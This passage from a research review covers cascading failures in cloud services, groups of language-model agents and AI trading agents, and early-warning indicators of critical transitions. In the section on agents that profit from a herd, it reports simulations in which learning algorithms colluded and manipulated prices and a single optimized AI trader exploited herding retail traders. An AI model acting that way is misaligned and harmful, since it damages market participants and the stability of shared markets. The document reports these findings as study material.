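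A cascade occurred in Microsoft's email gateways. Planned maintenance had reduced their capacity, and traffic from Teams, the company's messaging service, moved to them during North America's busiest hours. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports a 14% reduction in capacity, which would raise the load on each remaining server by about 16% even without the extra traffic. Microsoft considers such conditions normal, but a software defect made servers stop responding under the load. The system automatically moved their traffic to working servers, which also became overloaded. More than 80% of the affected gateways failed.

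Retries slowed the recovery from the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which analyzed internet traffic. Infoblox put the outage at almost 18 hours, but the times in Microsoft's final report, as summarized in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, give nearly 24. A flood of automated messages also hit the FAA's network, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of 22 regional control centers.

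### Whether cloud services could organize themselves

Of these systems, only the power grid has a detailed model in which the system's own growth and repairs bring it to a critical point. Blackout records are consistent with that model but don't confirm it. Watts, Motter and Lai, and Buldyrev and colleagues chose the connections and capacities in their models, so their results show how cascades spread but not why a system would become critical. The Amazon and Microsoft outages are also evidence of cascades, but not of self-organized criticality.

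Cloud computing has the two opposing forces of the blackout model, because demand grows and engineers strengthen what failed. After the 2025 outage, AWS said it would correct the faulty interaction between Enactors, limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, and slow incoming work when queues grow long.

But these repairs differ from an upgrade to a power line. Growing demand uses up the line's extra capacity, so the line eventually becomes vulnerable again. Growing demand doesn't undo a software fix, and the same failure can return only if someone introduces a new error. Cloud services would therefore resemble the grid most closely in failures caused by a lack of capacity. To find out whether cloud services self-organize, researchers would need several years of records, from before and after repairs, showing spare capacity and how many further failures each failure caused.

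## What is known about cascades among AI agents

Most of the programs behind the flash crashes and outages described so far followed fixed rules. The fourth premise is that AI agents make such cascades more likely or larger through their speed, number and similarity, and through the new connections they create. Hammond and colleagues warn that a minor change in the agents or their connections can dramatically alter the behavior of the whole group, yet developers still test AI systems in isolation. However, each of these four factors can raise the branching ratio R, lower it or leave it unchanged.

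### Speed, number, similarity and connections

When a failed agent passes a faulty result to others,

R = k × p,

where k is the number of agents that receive the result before someone stops it, and p is the share of them that fail because of it. Suppose an agent sends a faulty result to one other agent an hour, a tenth of the recipients fail, and a person stops the fault after five hours. The table shows how changes to this group affect R.

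| Change | Recipients (k) | Share that fail (p) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Agents work ten times as fast | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Agents work ten times as fast, and a program stops the fault after 30 minutes | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Ten times as many agents, each with as many contacts as before | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |
| All recipients run the sender's model, and 30% of them fail | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
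| Each agent sends its results to three others an hour | 15 | 10% | 1.5 |

Speed raises R if agents spread faults faster while people take just as long to stop them. Automatic checks cancel this effect if they speed up by the same factor. A fast agent could also use its speed to prevent a cascade, for example by checking a suspicious result against a second source before acting on it.

Adding agents does not by itself raise R. It produces more initial faults and raises the limit on how far a cascade can spread, but each failure still triggers as many others as before. The exception is when agents share a resource with fixed capacity. If twice as many agents use the same server, it has less spare capacity and one failure is more likely to cause the next. In a market, the agents' money matters more than their number, since a million small accounts that follow one rule sell as much as one fund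 with the same total holdings.

Similarity among agents mainly affects p, the chance that a faulty result misleads a recipient. Suppose a faulty result reaches five agents and misleads 30% of those that run the sender's model but only 5% of the others. If all five run the sender's model, the result misleads 1.5 agents on average, so R is 1.5. With ten equally common models, only about one recipient in ten runs the sender's model, and R falls to about 0.4. One advantage of similarity is that a single repair to a model protects every copy of it.

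Using several models helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites research in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

New connections give a fault more ways to spread, although in Watts's model they can also reduce each neighbor's influence. AI agents add a kind of connection that ordinary software lacks. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a compromised agent can persuade other agents as well as reach them through technical links. Suppose each failure causes 0.6 others through technical links and another 0.6 through persuasion. Cascades would die out with either route alone, but the two routes together give R = 1.2. Separating the agents' computer networks would bring R back to 0.6, but would not be enough to make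 cascades die out if persuasion alone had an R above 1.

Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages. *Collective Criticality through Adaptive Investor-Market Feedback* (Liu, Qiu and Guo, 2026) models investors who respond only to market returns. Rising returns make them more optimistic, and their optimism raises returns further. The strength of this feedback depends on how strongly investors react to returns and how strongly returns react to investors. Below a critical point, any shared mood fades. Above it, most of the market becomes optimistic or pessimistic and stays that way. The model has no mechanism that moves the market toward this critical point. The investors in the model are not AI agents, but trading agents that never communicate could affect one another through prices in the same way.

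### Cascades of messages in groups of language models

The largest laboratory measurements are of messages between agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. All agents in a group ran the same model with the same instructions, and larger groups received more work. An agent could split a task into parts, revise or contradict an earlier claim, or merge several claims into one. Venkatesh and Cui recorded over 1.5 million interactions and defined a cascade as everything that followed from one initial claim.

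| What they counted | Exponent | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Events that followed from one delegated task | 2.28 | 118 |
| Successive revisions of one claim | 2.41 | 74 |
| Agents that contradicted the same claim | 2.16 | 83 |
| Claims merged in one step | 2.71 | 33 |
| All events that followed from one claim | 2.22 | 1,320 |

In all five cases, a power law with an upper cutoff fitted better than a log-normal distribution or a pure power law. The exponents for individual combinations of task and network ranged from 1.82 to 3.07. Planning tasks in densely connected groups produced the heaviest tails.

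Venkatesh and Cui write that coordination "operates near criticality but remains finite". They base this on a model of cascade growth in which each claim leads to about one new claim on average. They test cascade sizes, how effort is distributed among agents and how the largest cascades grow, but not this average.

The exponents do not fit an ordinary critical branching process, which has an exponent of 3/2 and no finite average cascade size. A power law with an exponent above 2 has a finite average, and its large events are much rarer. Cascades larger than 100 events are about 3 times as common as those larger than 1,000 when the exponent is 3/2, and about 17 times as common when it is 2.22.

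Preferential attachment explains such exponents more naturally. In these groups, agents tended to build on claims that had already attracted responses, and this tendency was stronger in larger groups. In large groups, the most active tenth of the agents did about a third of the work, although all the agents started with the same abilities.

A simple model shows that preferential attachment can produce the same exponent without a critical point. Each new message starts a thread with probability q, and otherwise replies to an earlier message picked at random. Long threads therefore attract more replies. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1955 that the sizes in such a process follow a power law with exponent

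1 + 1/(1 − q).

If 18% of messages start new threads, the exponent is 2.22. Each message receives 0.82 replies on average, so R is 0.82 and the average thread has between five and six messages. The power law appears even though R is below 1, because the oldest threads have had the longest to grow.

The largest cascade also grew with the number of agents, roughly as that number to the power 0.85, so it was about 34 times as large in a group of 512 as in a group of eight. At a critical point, the cutoff in cascade size should rise as a system grows, but larger groups also had more tasks and so more chances to produce a large cascade. Venkatesh and Cui calculate that drawing more cascades from one fixed power law would give growth with a power of 0.82, so the observed growth is weak evidence of criticality.

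A large cascade of messages can be useful, as when agents split a hard problem into many parts or argue at length about the answer. Agents performed worse when they kept opening new branches without merging the results. In small cascades and small groups, they merged results about once for every five steps that expanded the work, compared with once for every 14 in the largest cascades among 512 agents. Task success peaked at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of runs at the highest levels failed.

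As a remedy, Venkatesh and Cui then tested a program that compared expansion with merging in each cascade. When expansion ran too far ahead, the program made agents merge open branches before starting new ones. The success rate rose by about 2% for question answering in a chain of agents and by 12% for planning in densely connected groups, relative to the same groups without the program. The largest cascades became smaller, but the distribution kept its heavy tail. Merging at fixed intervals cut cascades off too early.

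The remedy is useful whether or not the groups were near a critical point, because it acts only where unfinished claims accumulate and leaves fewer of them for other agents to build on. Further tests should use newer models, since the experiments included small models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 7B. The largest cascade had 1,320 events with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two, and 440 with Qwen.

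### Repeated phrases on a site for agents

MoltBook, a discussion site where only AI agents can post, provides records of agents in actual use. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyzed three weeks of activity on the site in January and February 2026, covering 90,704 agents and 2.73 million interactions. It identified 10,323 cascades, whose sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 2.57. The power law fit much better than an exponential distribution but only marginally better than a log-normal distribution (p = 0.030).

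The definition of a cascade is a more serious problem than the fit. Yee and Koh grouped posts by different agents that shared a phrase of two to five words, and treated the earliest post as the source. But two agents may use the same phrase because they run the same model or discuss the same news. Yee and Koh acknowledge that the method can also miss an idea that spreads in different words. They classed about 97% of the cascades as text or memes, 317 as skills and only six as behavior, so even a perfect power law in these data would be weak evidence about failures.

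The records include findings on repeated exposure that bear on how a fault might spread. In the fitted equation, the chance that an agent adopts a phrase rises from under 1% with no exposure to about 9% after ten exposures, and levels off at about 22% after 20. In a separate analysis, each further exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, perhaps because the most receptive agents had already adopted the phrase. A message that keeps circulating may therefore run out of agents to convince.

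Activity was also very uneven. About 93.5% of the agents belonged to a barely active periphery, while 77 were highly connected hubs. An average R for the whole site could therefore be well below 1 even if a fault that started at a hub usually spread widely.

### Whether AI agents react less to rumors

AI agents could make a shared system safer if they reacted less than people do to what others are doing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. But it also describes simulations in which similar instructions led agents to act alike, and one with up to 1,000 agents in which optimism spread and created self-fulfilling bubbles.

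The behavior of AI agents also depends on the type of AI. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a fund. Large withdrawals can damage the fund for those who stay, so each investor has to consider what the others will do. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well, but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models understood the structure of the game but held more varied beliefs. An ECB research bulletin (2026) on the same work concludes that the language models were less prone to runs but less predictable.

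An agent that ignores the crowd can still be fooled by false news. Wang and Saxena tested three language models that each managed one shareholding. All three sold everything after a single fake headline. They also sold after past hoaxes, including a fake press release in 2000 that cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. This was largely a common-cause failure, because each agent would have sold even if no other agent had. Their orders arrived at almost the same time, and the trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs.

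In a different simulation, without any false news, feedback from 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash like the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. If each fall caused a further fall R times as large, with R constant, R would be 0.47, since 9.2/(1 − 0.47) is about 17.3. A market can therefore fall almost twice as far because of its agents and still be well below the critical point. The number 400 is meaningful only relative to the size of the simulated market, so it is not an estimate of how many agents would endanger a real one.

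Two controls removed both effects. One froze an agent's orders without waiting for the language model, and the other enforced a strict loss limit outside the model. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading systems and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the model in any of them. These systems are academic designs, and companies may add controls before using them.

### Shared models and synchronized selling

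Many clients of different companies may receive advice from the same few AI models. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents advise clients, check their risk and trade for them. The simulation uses 33 years of returns for 20 large US companies. The agents follow fixed rules, but the correlation between their views comes from tests of real language models.

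Kohli first calculates how many independent investors would vary as much in their average view as this population does. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

N = 1 / [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)].

Here h is the share of variation in views that comes from individual clients, and ρ is the share of the remaining variation that is common to all models. H measures how concentrated use is among providers, from 1 if everyone uses the same provider to nearly 0 if many providers have equal shares. If h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which is the current concentration of chatbot use, N is only 2.0. Even perfect diversification of providers would raise N only to 3.5, because the variation common to all models would remain.

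Correlated views do not necessarily cause cascades. For those, Kohli uses a formula with the same form as the one for the average avalanche:

total fall = initial fall / (1 − κ).

The feedback κ is the further percentage fall in prices that the agents cause for each 1% fall, so it corresponds to R. Suppose the agents hold 10% of the market, and half of them sell 2% of their holdings for every 1% fall in prices. A 1% fall then leads them to sell 0.1% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 5%, these sales lower prices by another 0.5%, so κ is 0.5. Repeated rounds of selling bring the total fall to 2%. If the agents held 20% of the market, κ would be 1 and the fall would have no limit.

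That limit depends on the assumption that price impact is proportional to sales. In Kohli's main model, price impact grows as the square root of the amount sold, as research on large trades suggests. A sale four times as large then lowers the price only twice as much, so cascades limit themselves. Kohli found no critical share when agents held between 1% and 15% of the market. Even when impact was proportional, every agent had selling rules, and agents held up to 20% of the market, the estimated feedback reached only 0.06.

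The agents still caused large losses. Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, they lowered the market by 0.6% when they held 1% of it, 1.4% when they held 5% and 2.2% when they held 15%. An index for forecasting these losses worked equally well with and without the estimated feedback. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents that sell at the same time for the same reason, which is closer to a common-cause failure than to a cascade.

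The simulation advances one day at a time, so it may understate feedback within a day, such as that in the 2010 flash crash. Kohli also leaves out professional traders who might buy from the agents or sell ahead of them.

### Why changing the automation worked better than changing the models

In Kohli's simulation, using more models hardly affected market-wide selling. An agent that prefers one stock usually buys it with money from another, so shared preferences mostly cause crowding in individual stocks. The whole market falls when agents cut their total holdings together. Two common rules make them do this: sell when prices become more volatile, and halve a client's exposure after a loss of more than 15%.

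Kohli compared several remedies for the case where agents held 5% of the market. The table shows how each remedy changed the falls that agents caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

| Remedy | Change in the size of the falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | 0% |
| More personal advice | +6% |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
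| A cap on the agents' total trading when it becomes heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's selling rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Varying the settings worked best for rules that respond to volatility, while slower trading worked best for rules that respond to losses. If agents sell at different volatility levels, such as 20% and 25%, fewer of them sell on the same day.

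More varied views can even make a market-wide fall slightly worse. Suppose two stocks start in balance and agents sell one unit of each. With square-root impact, each price falls by 1. If agents with strong shared views had already bought four units of one stock and sold four of the other, the same sales would lower the prices by only 0.27 and 0.24. More varied views keep the stocks closer to balance, so the same sales lower prices more. The effect depends on the square-root rule and almost disappeared when Kohli made price impact proportional to sales.

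Nagaraj and Lee reach a different conclusion about diversification. In their theory, agents that share a model share a risk, and adding more agents does not reduce it. They recommend limiting dependence on any one model before problems occur. Their numbers are illustrative, but one of Kohli's tests supports the recommendation for faults in a single model. When false information affected only one provider's agents, the market fell by 1.05% if the provider had 80% of the agents and by 0.19% if it had 10%. When the information reached every provider, the market fell by about the same amount regardless of their shares. Diversification therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model, while varied selling rules help when a shock reaches all the models.

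Kohli also replayed seven periods of falling prices with the agents added. With 10% of the market, they deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, and the combined remedy reduced this to 2.5 points. But in the slower crash of 2008, the same selling rule made the low point about 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and bought again before prices reached the bottom.

### Agents that profit from a herd

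A learning agent might steady a market by trading against a herd, but only if doing so is profitable. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, shows that it may not be. In the model, a formula sets the price from the assets in a shared pool. Some traders always follow the last price movement, so the market has a herd from the start. Other traders can join the herd, trade against it or stay out.

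Trading against this herd loses money on average because its orders tend to continue the last movement. Joining it for one round earns, on average,

Mq − c,

where M is how far the herd moves the price, q is the probability that the next movement is in the same direction, and c is the fee.

Suppose news typically moves the price by 1% and the herd moves it by 0.2%. If nobody else joins, q is 58% and joining earns 0.116% before the fee. As more traders join, q rises toward 70% and the gain toward 0.141%. With a fee of 0.13%, joining is profitable only if the joiners together trade more than about one and a half times as much as the original herd. Learning agents all join if trading by joiners is above that level and leave if it is below.

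Market makers can restore stability by absorbing some of the herd's orders. AI market makers could do the same, but in the model they all leave together once the traders who join the herd have enough capital to make market making unprofitable. They return only after that capital has fallen well below the level at which they left. This tipping point does not support the idea that learning agents keep a market near a critical point.

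The feedback would also be hard to notice in ordinary price statistics. Aldridge compares a market of traders who follow the last price movement with a market of traders who oppose it. Price changes over a single round have exactly the same distribution in both markets. But if the traders move prices as much as typical news does, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 rounds on average in the market of followers and 1.2 in the market of opponents.

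Agents could also learn to start the price movement that a herd follows. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, models informed speculators that anticipate how their trades will affect later prices. In the model, the speculators buy aggressively together to create a bubble among trend-following investors, and later sell together to take their profits. Goldstein (2026), in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum, reports that learning algorithms in simulated markets also colluded and manipulated prices, which reduced the supply of available orders and made prices more fragile.

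A single AI speculator can be enough to manipulate a market. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated one optimized trader and 20,000 retail traders who herd. The optimized trader learned to exploit the others in repeated cycles. As the title indicates, these cycles required square-root price impact. That property also limits cascades in Kohli's model, so a market that dampens accidental selling can still reward an agent that causes price swings on purpose.

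These results weaken the assumption that better optimizers will smooth out disturbances. Grains fall on a sandpile regardless of its state, but a speculator can wait to sell until a market is fragile. Even a subcritical market could therefore crash often if agents profit from large disturbances.

### Evidence from live trading

AI agents already trade with real money. Wang and Saxena cite Robinhood's report that it had more than 150,000 accounts for agent trading by September 2026, and a public warning from the Bank of England in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how many use the same model, so it cannot be compared with the market shares in Kohli's simulation.

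Orders from existing trading programs provide some indirect evidence of feedback. *Algorithmic Market Making Can Lead to Rough Volatility Through the Order Book* (2026) describes programs that adjust their orders whenever they receive new information, including other programs' adjustments, so one adjustment can trigger more. In six months of records from the exchange Binance, covering about 790 million orders, order flow was irregular in a similar way to order flow from simulated programs. The theory predicts this pattern when order flow is close to instability, but it does not explain what would bring a market to that state or keep it there.

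There is much less direct evidence about AI agents. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* measures herding in live agent trading or records coordination across firms in a live market. The crashes and synchronized selling described here occurred in simulations, some of which used decisions by real language models. Venkatesh and Cui measured actual messages between language models, but under laboratory conditions. The MoltBook data come from deployed agents, but they record the spread of phrases, not failures.

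Measuring R among live trading agents would require records of which model each agent used, what information it received and which orders it placed. Researchers could then separate common causes from cascades by replaying each agent's information to it without the price changes that other agents caused. The same records could show whether R rises when agents become faster or when more of them use the same model.

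## Early-warning indicators and their limits

Operators who cannot measure the branching ratio R directly may still notice that a shared system recovers more slowly from small disturbances than it used to. Many systems show this critical slowing down as they approach a threshold. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) suggests that a wide class of systems, from ecosystems to financial markets, may give similar warnings, but it describes predicting a critical point before a system reaches it as extremely difficult.

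### Why recovery slows near a threshold

Let x be a system's distance from its normal state, such as the number of extra requests waiting in a queue. In each round, a share φ of this deviation remains and a new random disturbance arrives:

x(t + 1) = φx(t) + noise.

At φ = 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears in one round. At φ = 0.99, this takes 69 rounds, so new disturbances pile up on old ones. If V is the variance of x and s² the variance of the noise, V stays the same from round to round only if V = φ²V + s². Therefore

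V = s² / (1 − φ²).

| φ | Rounds until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance, relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

The correlation between one value of x and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals φ. As a system nears the threshold at φ = 1, its autocorrelation and variance should therefore rise.

In a branching process, φ is the same as R. But recovery can also slow down where R gives no warning. Van Rooyen's overloaded queue collapsed when R was only 0.17. If van Rooyen's equation for total work x (as a share of capacity) also holds from one round to the next, a small amount of extra work changes in each round by the factor

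φ = R(1 + θx),

where θ is the deadline. The part in brackets includes the delay that extra work imposes on every other task.

| Outside work | R | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

φ reaches 1 when outside work is just above 0.65, which is where the queue collapses. An operator who timed how long small backlogs lasted would see trouble coming, while one who counted triggered tasks would not.

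### How researchers look for slowing down

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard procedure. An analyst subtracts a smoothed version of the record, so that a long-term trend does not look like slow recovery. The analyst then calculates autocorrelation and variance within a window, often half as long as the record, and slides the window forward one observation at a time.

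Kendall's τ measures how consistently an indicator has risen. It is the share of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower, so it equals 1 if every value is higher than the one before. If autocorrelation is 0.30, then 0.40, 0.35 and 0.50, the later value is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Neighboring windows share almost all their data, so one chance fluctuation can raise many values in a row and produce a high τ. Careful researchers therefore generate artificial records in which no threshold is near and count how many show an equally strong trend. They also repeat the analysis with different windows and amounts of smoothing.

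The procedure needs a lot of data. The standard error of φ is about √((1 − φ²)/n) for n observations. With 100 observations and φ = 0.9, it is 0.04, which is too large to tell 0.9 reliably from 0.95. With 1,000 observations it is 0.014.

Other indicators look for different traces of the same approach:

- Skewness measures whether fluctuations have become lopsided. It can change near a threshold because the system recovers more slowly from deviations towards the threshold than from deviations away from it.
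- Flickering occurs when strong disturbances push a system back and forth between two states before it settles in the new one.
- Spatial correlation rises when neighboring parts of a system start to fluctuate together. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, present methods for such spatial patterns.

### A lake and ten beehives

The best evidence that these indicators can work comes from a controlled experiment on two neighboring lakes. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to one lake over three years to destabilize its food web, and monitored the other as a control. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had completely changed.

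Indicators did much worse in beehives. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the temperature of ten colonies, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. The study tested how often each indicator rose more consistently in a collapsing colony than in a surviving one (or, for average temperature, fell more consistently). Guessing would give 50%.

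| Indicator | Daily data | Data every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 32% | 53% |
| Autocorrelation | 48% | 38% |
| Average temperature | 57% | 66% |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, but they also rose in colonies that survived. Average temperature was a slightly better indicator, although ten colonies are too few to establish how reliable any of these indicators is. Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony that slowly approached a threshold. The signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a single year of data was not enough, however often they took measurements.

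The comparison with average temperature is useful for operators of AI agents. Before they adopt an indicator based on slowing down, they should check that it predicts failures better than a simpler measure, such as average load.

### Rising variance before market crashes

Stock markets have long records, so researchers can count false alarms. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined 115 years of daily Dow Jones values. Autocorrelation did not rise strongly before any crash, but variance did. In 16 periods, Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently an indicator rises, exceeded 0.9 for variance and a related measure.

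| What followed the alarm | Number of alarms |
|---|---|
| The crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 | 5 |
| Smaller crises | 4 |
| No known crisis | 7 |

A warning preceded every major crash, by anywhere from about two months to more than four years. By the dates Guttal and colleagues list, an alarm was active for about 22 of the 115 years. The alarm for the crash of 2000 began in December 1995, and the index roughly doubled before the crash.

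In the equation for V, larger disturbances increase the variance of the noise, s², without changing φ, which could explain why variance rises alone. Guttal and colleagues conclude that growing shocks caused the crashes and that the markets were not close to a tipping point. Slow recovery may also be hard to see in prices, because traders can profit from any predictable return to normal, and their trades remove it. *Empirical symptoms of catastrophic bifurcation transitions on financial markets* (Kozłowska, Gubiec and colleagues, 2014) did report slowing down and flickering, but in a bubble connected with the recent financial crisis, not in a long record that includes quiet years.

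In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) examined seven Bitcoin price crashes, including the one in October 2025, using 39 combinations of settings for each. Before five of the crashes, the autocorrelation of prices rose significantly in at least two thirds of the combinations. Before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs, it did so in very few. This fits the theory, because a crash set off by a surprise has no gradual approach to detect. But the evidence is weak, because the median τ was only 0.05 for one of the five crashes, in August 2024, and Garcia Seuma did not compare the price results with ordinary periods.

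Garcia Seuma did make that comparison for another measure, the ratio of buying to selling by traders who accept the best available price. The variance of this ratio fell before all six crashes with data, but before only about half of 300 ordinary moments. The crashes as a group clearly differed from ordinary periods, but two of the six were within the normal range. The measure would therefore make a poor alarm, and its variance fell when critical slowing down predicts that it should rise.

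### VPIN and the 2010 flash crash

Another kind of indicator tracks orders instead of prices. Market makers lose money when better-informed traders all buy or all sell, and may then withdraw from the market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, proposed a measure of one-sided trading called VPIN and reported that it had risen in the hours and days before the crash of 6 May 2010.

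To calculate VPIN, an analyst splits trading into buckets of equal volume, divides the difference between buying and selling in each bucket by the bucket's volume, and averages the results over recent buckets. The data do not show which side started a trade, so an early version counted all trades in a minute as buying if the price had risen and as selling if it had fallen.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011), Andersen and Bondarenko dispute that VPIN gave a useful warning. VPIN stood at 0.53 just before the crash, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days since January 2008, about once a month. It reached its record high only after the crash.

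They also found that VPIN rises automatically when trading speeds up. Suppose each minute's trades are either all buys or all sells, with equal probability. If a bucket takes ten minutes to fill, the buying and selling minutes mostly cancel, and the average imbalance is 25%. If trading is five times as fast, the bucket fills in two minutes and the average imbalance is 50%, so VPIN doubles even though trading is no more one-sided.

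VPIN's developers rejected the critique in a 2012 comment, also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, writing that it attacked "a methodology we do not advocate". Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, replied that a newer version of VPIN had the same problems, and that neither version improved volatility forecasts that already accounted for current volume and volatility. Half an hour before the crash, the newer version was near its 80th percentile, while the VIX, a standard index of expected volatility, was near its 99th percentile relative to its average over the previous month.

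The developers had also described a possible rule that would halt trading whenever VPIN exceeded its 90th percentile. With the newer version, the rule would have halted trading on about 16% of days. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) still describes VPIN's value as disputed, but such frequent halts are a strong argument against using it as an automatic trigger.

### Sornette's model of bubbles

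Didier Sornette's bubble model looks for a pattern of growth instead of slow recovery. In *Crashes as critical points* (2000), Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette argued that imitation among traders makes a crash more and more likely. Investors stay in the market only if prices rise faster to make up for the growing risk. The logarithm of the price then follows

ln p(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m + C(t_c − t)^m cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + ψ).

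Here t_c is the most likely time of a crash. Because m is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, the price climbs ever more steeply as t_c approaches. The cosine adds oscillations that become shorter. At ω = 9.1, each is half as long as the one before, so the price might peak 16, 8, 4 and 2 weeks before t_c.

Unlike critical slowing down, this model gives a date, which makes it easier to test. But the model allows a bubble to end without a crash, so a single failed forecast does not refute it. The formula has seven adjustable parameters, so it can fit many rising prices. The better test is how often forecasts made in advance come true, including those for bubbles that never burst. The model also assumes a bubble, so it would not apply to AI agents that slowly use up spare capacity or stock.

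### Detectors that learn from simulations

Neural networks can look for more complicated patterns than a rise in variance. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on simulated records, each labeled with the type of transition that followed, or as having none. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues report in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* (2022) that their network, EWSNet, reliably recognized real climate shifts and population collapses after training only on simulations.

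Later networks address some limits of this approach. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) predict when a transition will occur, even from irregular measurements. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), a study of Atlantic ocean currents, estimates the probability of a transition when slow change, rapid change and random shocks all contribute.

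*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) introduced TipPFN, a model trained on about 3.7 million simulated tasks. It estimates a system's distance from its threshold on a scale from 1 (a stable starting point) to 0 (the threshold). It can use up to three earlier records of the same system as examples. Across 13 systems from climate science, engineering and biology, it detected transitions earlier and more accurately than variance, autocorrelation and older networks did.

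This could help with AI agents, because there are few records of their collapses to learn from. But TipPFN's training simulations push a small mathematical system towards its threshold, and do not contain thousands of agents that learn from one another and change their own limits. Developers could add simulated groups of AI agents to the training data and then test the detector on a type of group it has not seen.

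### Why success after the fact is misleading

Many tests of early warnings begin with a known collapse and look for signals before it. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows why this makes the signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under constant conditions, so no threshold was approaching. Still, 266 populations collapsed by chance, and in many of them variance and autocorrelation had risen strongly beforehand.

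To collapse by chance, a population has to decline many times in quick succession. Such a run looks like slow recovery, even though the population still tends strongly to return to its normal size. A method that fitted an explicit model of an approaching threshold gave no false signals in any of the 266 cases. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that any unusually large deviation can produce the same false signals, even if no collapse follows.

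A fair test therefore counts alarms over a whole record, as Guttal and colleagues did. It also sets a time limit for each warning. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) argues that a prediction's skill can't be measured without a time limit, because a warning that never expires can never be wrong.

Even an accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms if crashes are rare. Suppose an indicator predicts 80% of crashes a week ahead and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks. If a crash occurs once in 500 weeks, only about one alarm in 32 is genuine. Acting on every alarm is then worthwhile only if a crash does more than about 32 times as much harm as the action, assuming the action prevents the crash completely. Postponing a software update could meet this condition when closing a market would not, because it is less disruptive.

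### Thresholds that give little or no warning

Critical slowing down occurs only under certain conditions, which Du Plessis and colleagues list as a slow and steady approach to the threshold, small and simple disturbances, and enough good data. Groups of AI agents could easily violate the first two. Updating many agents overnight may push a system past its threshold in one step, and one unusual input can disturb every copy of a model.

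A large enough shock can push a system into another state while it is still far from its threshold, so there is no approach to detect. Rapid change can do the same. If demand for a service doubles within a minute but new servers take ten minutes to start, the service can fail even though it could have handled the same demand after a slower rise. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, note that in nonbiological systems the strength of warning signals depends partly on how fast the transition comes. Bouchaud's restaurant also gives no warning, because the room stays full at every price below the one that empties it.

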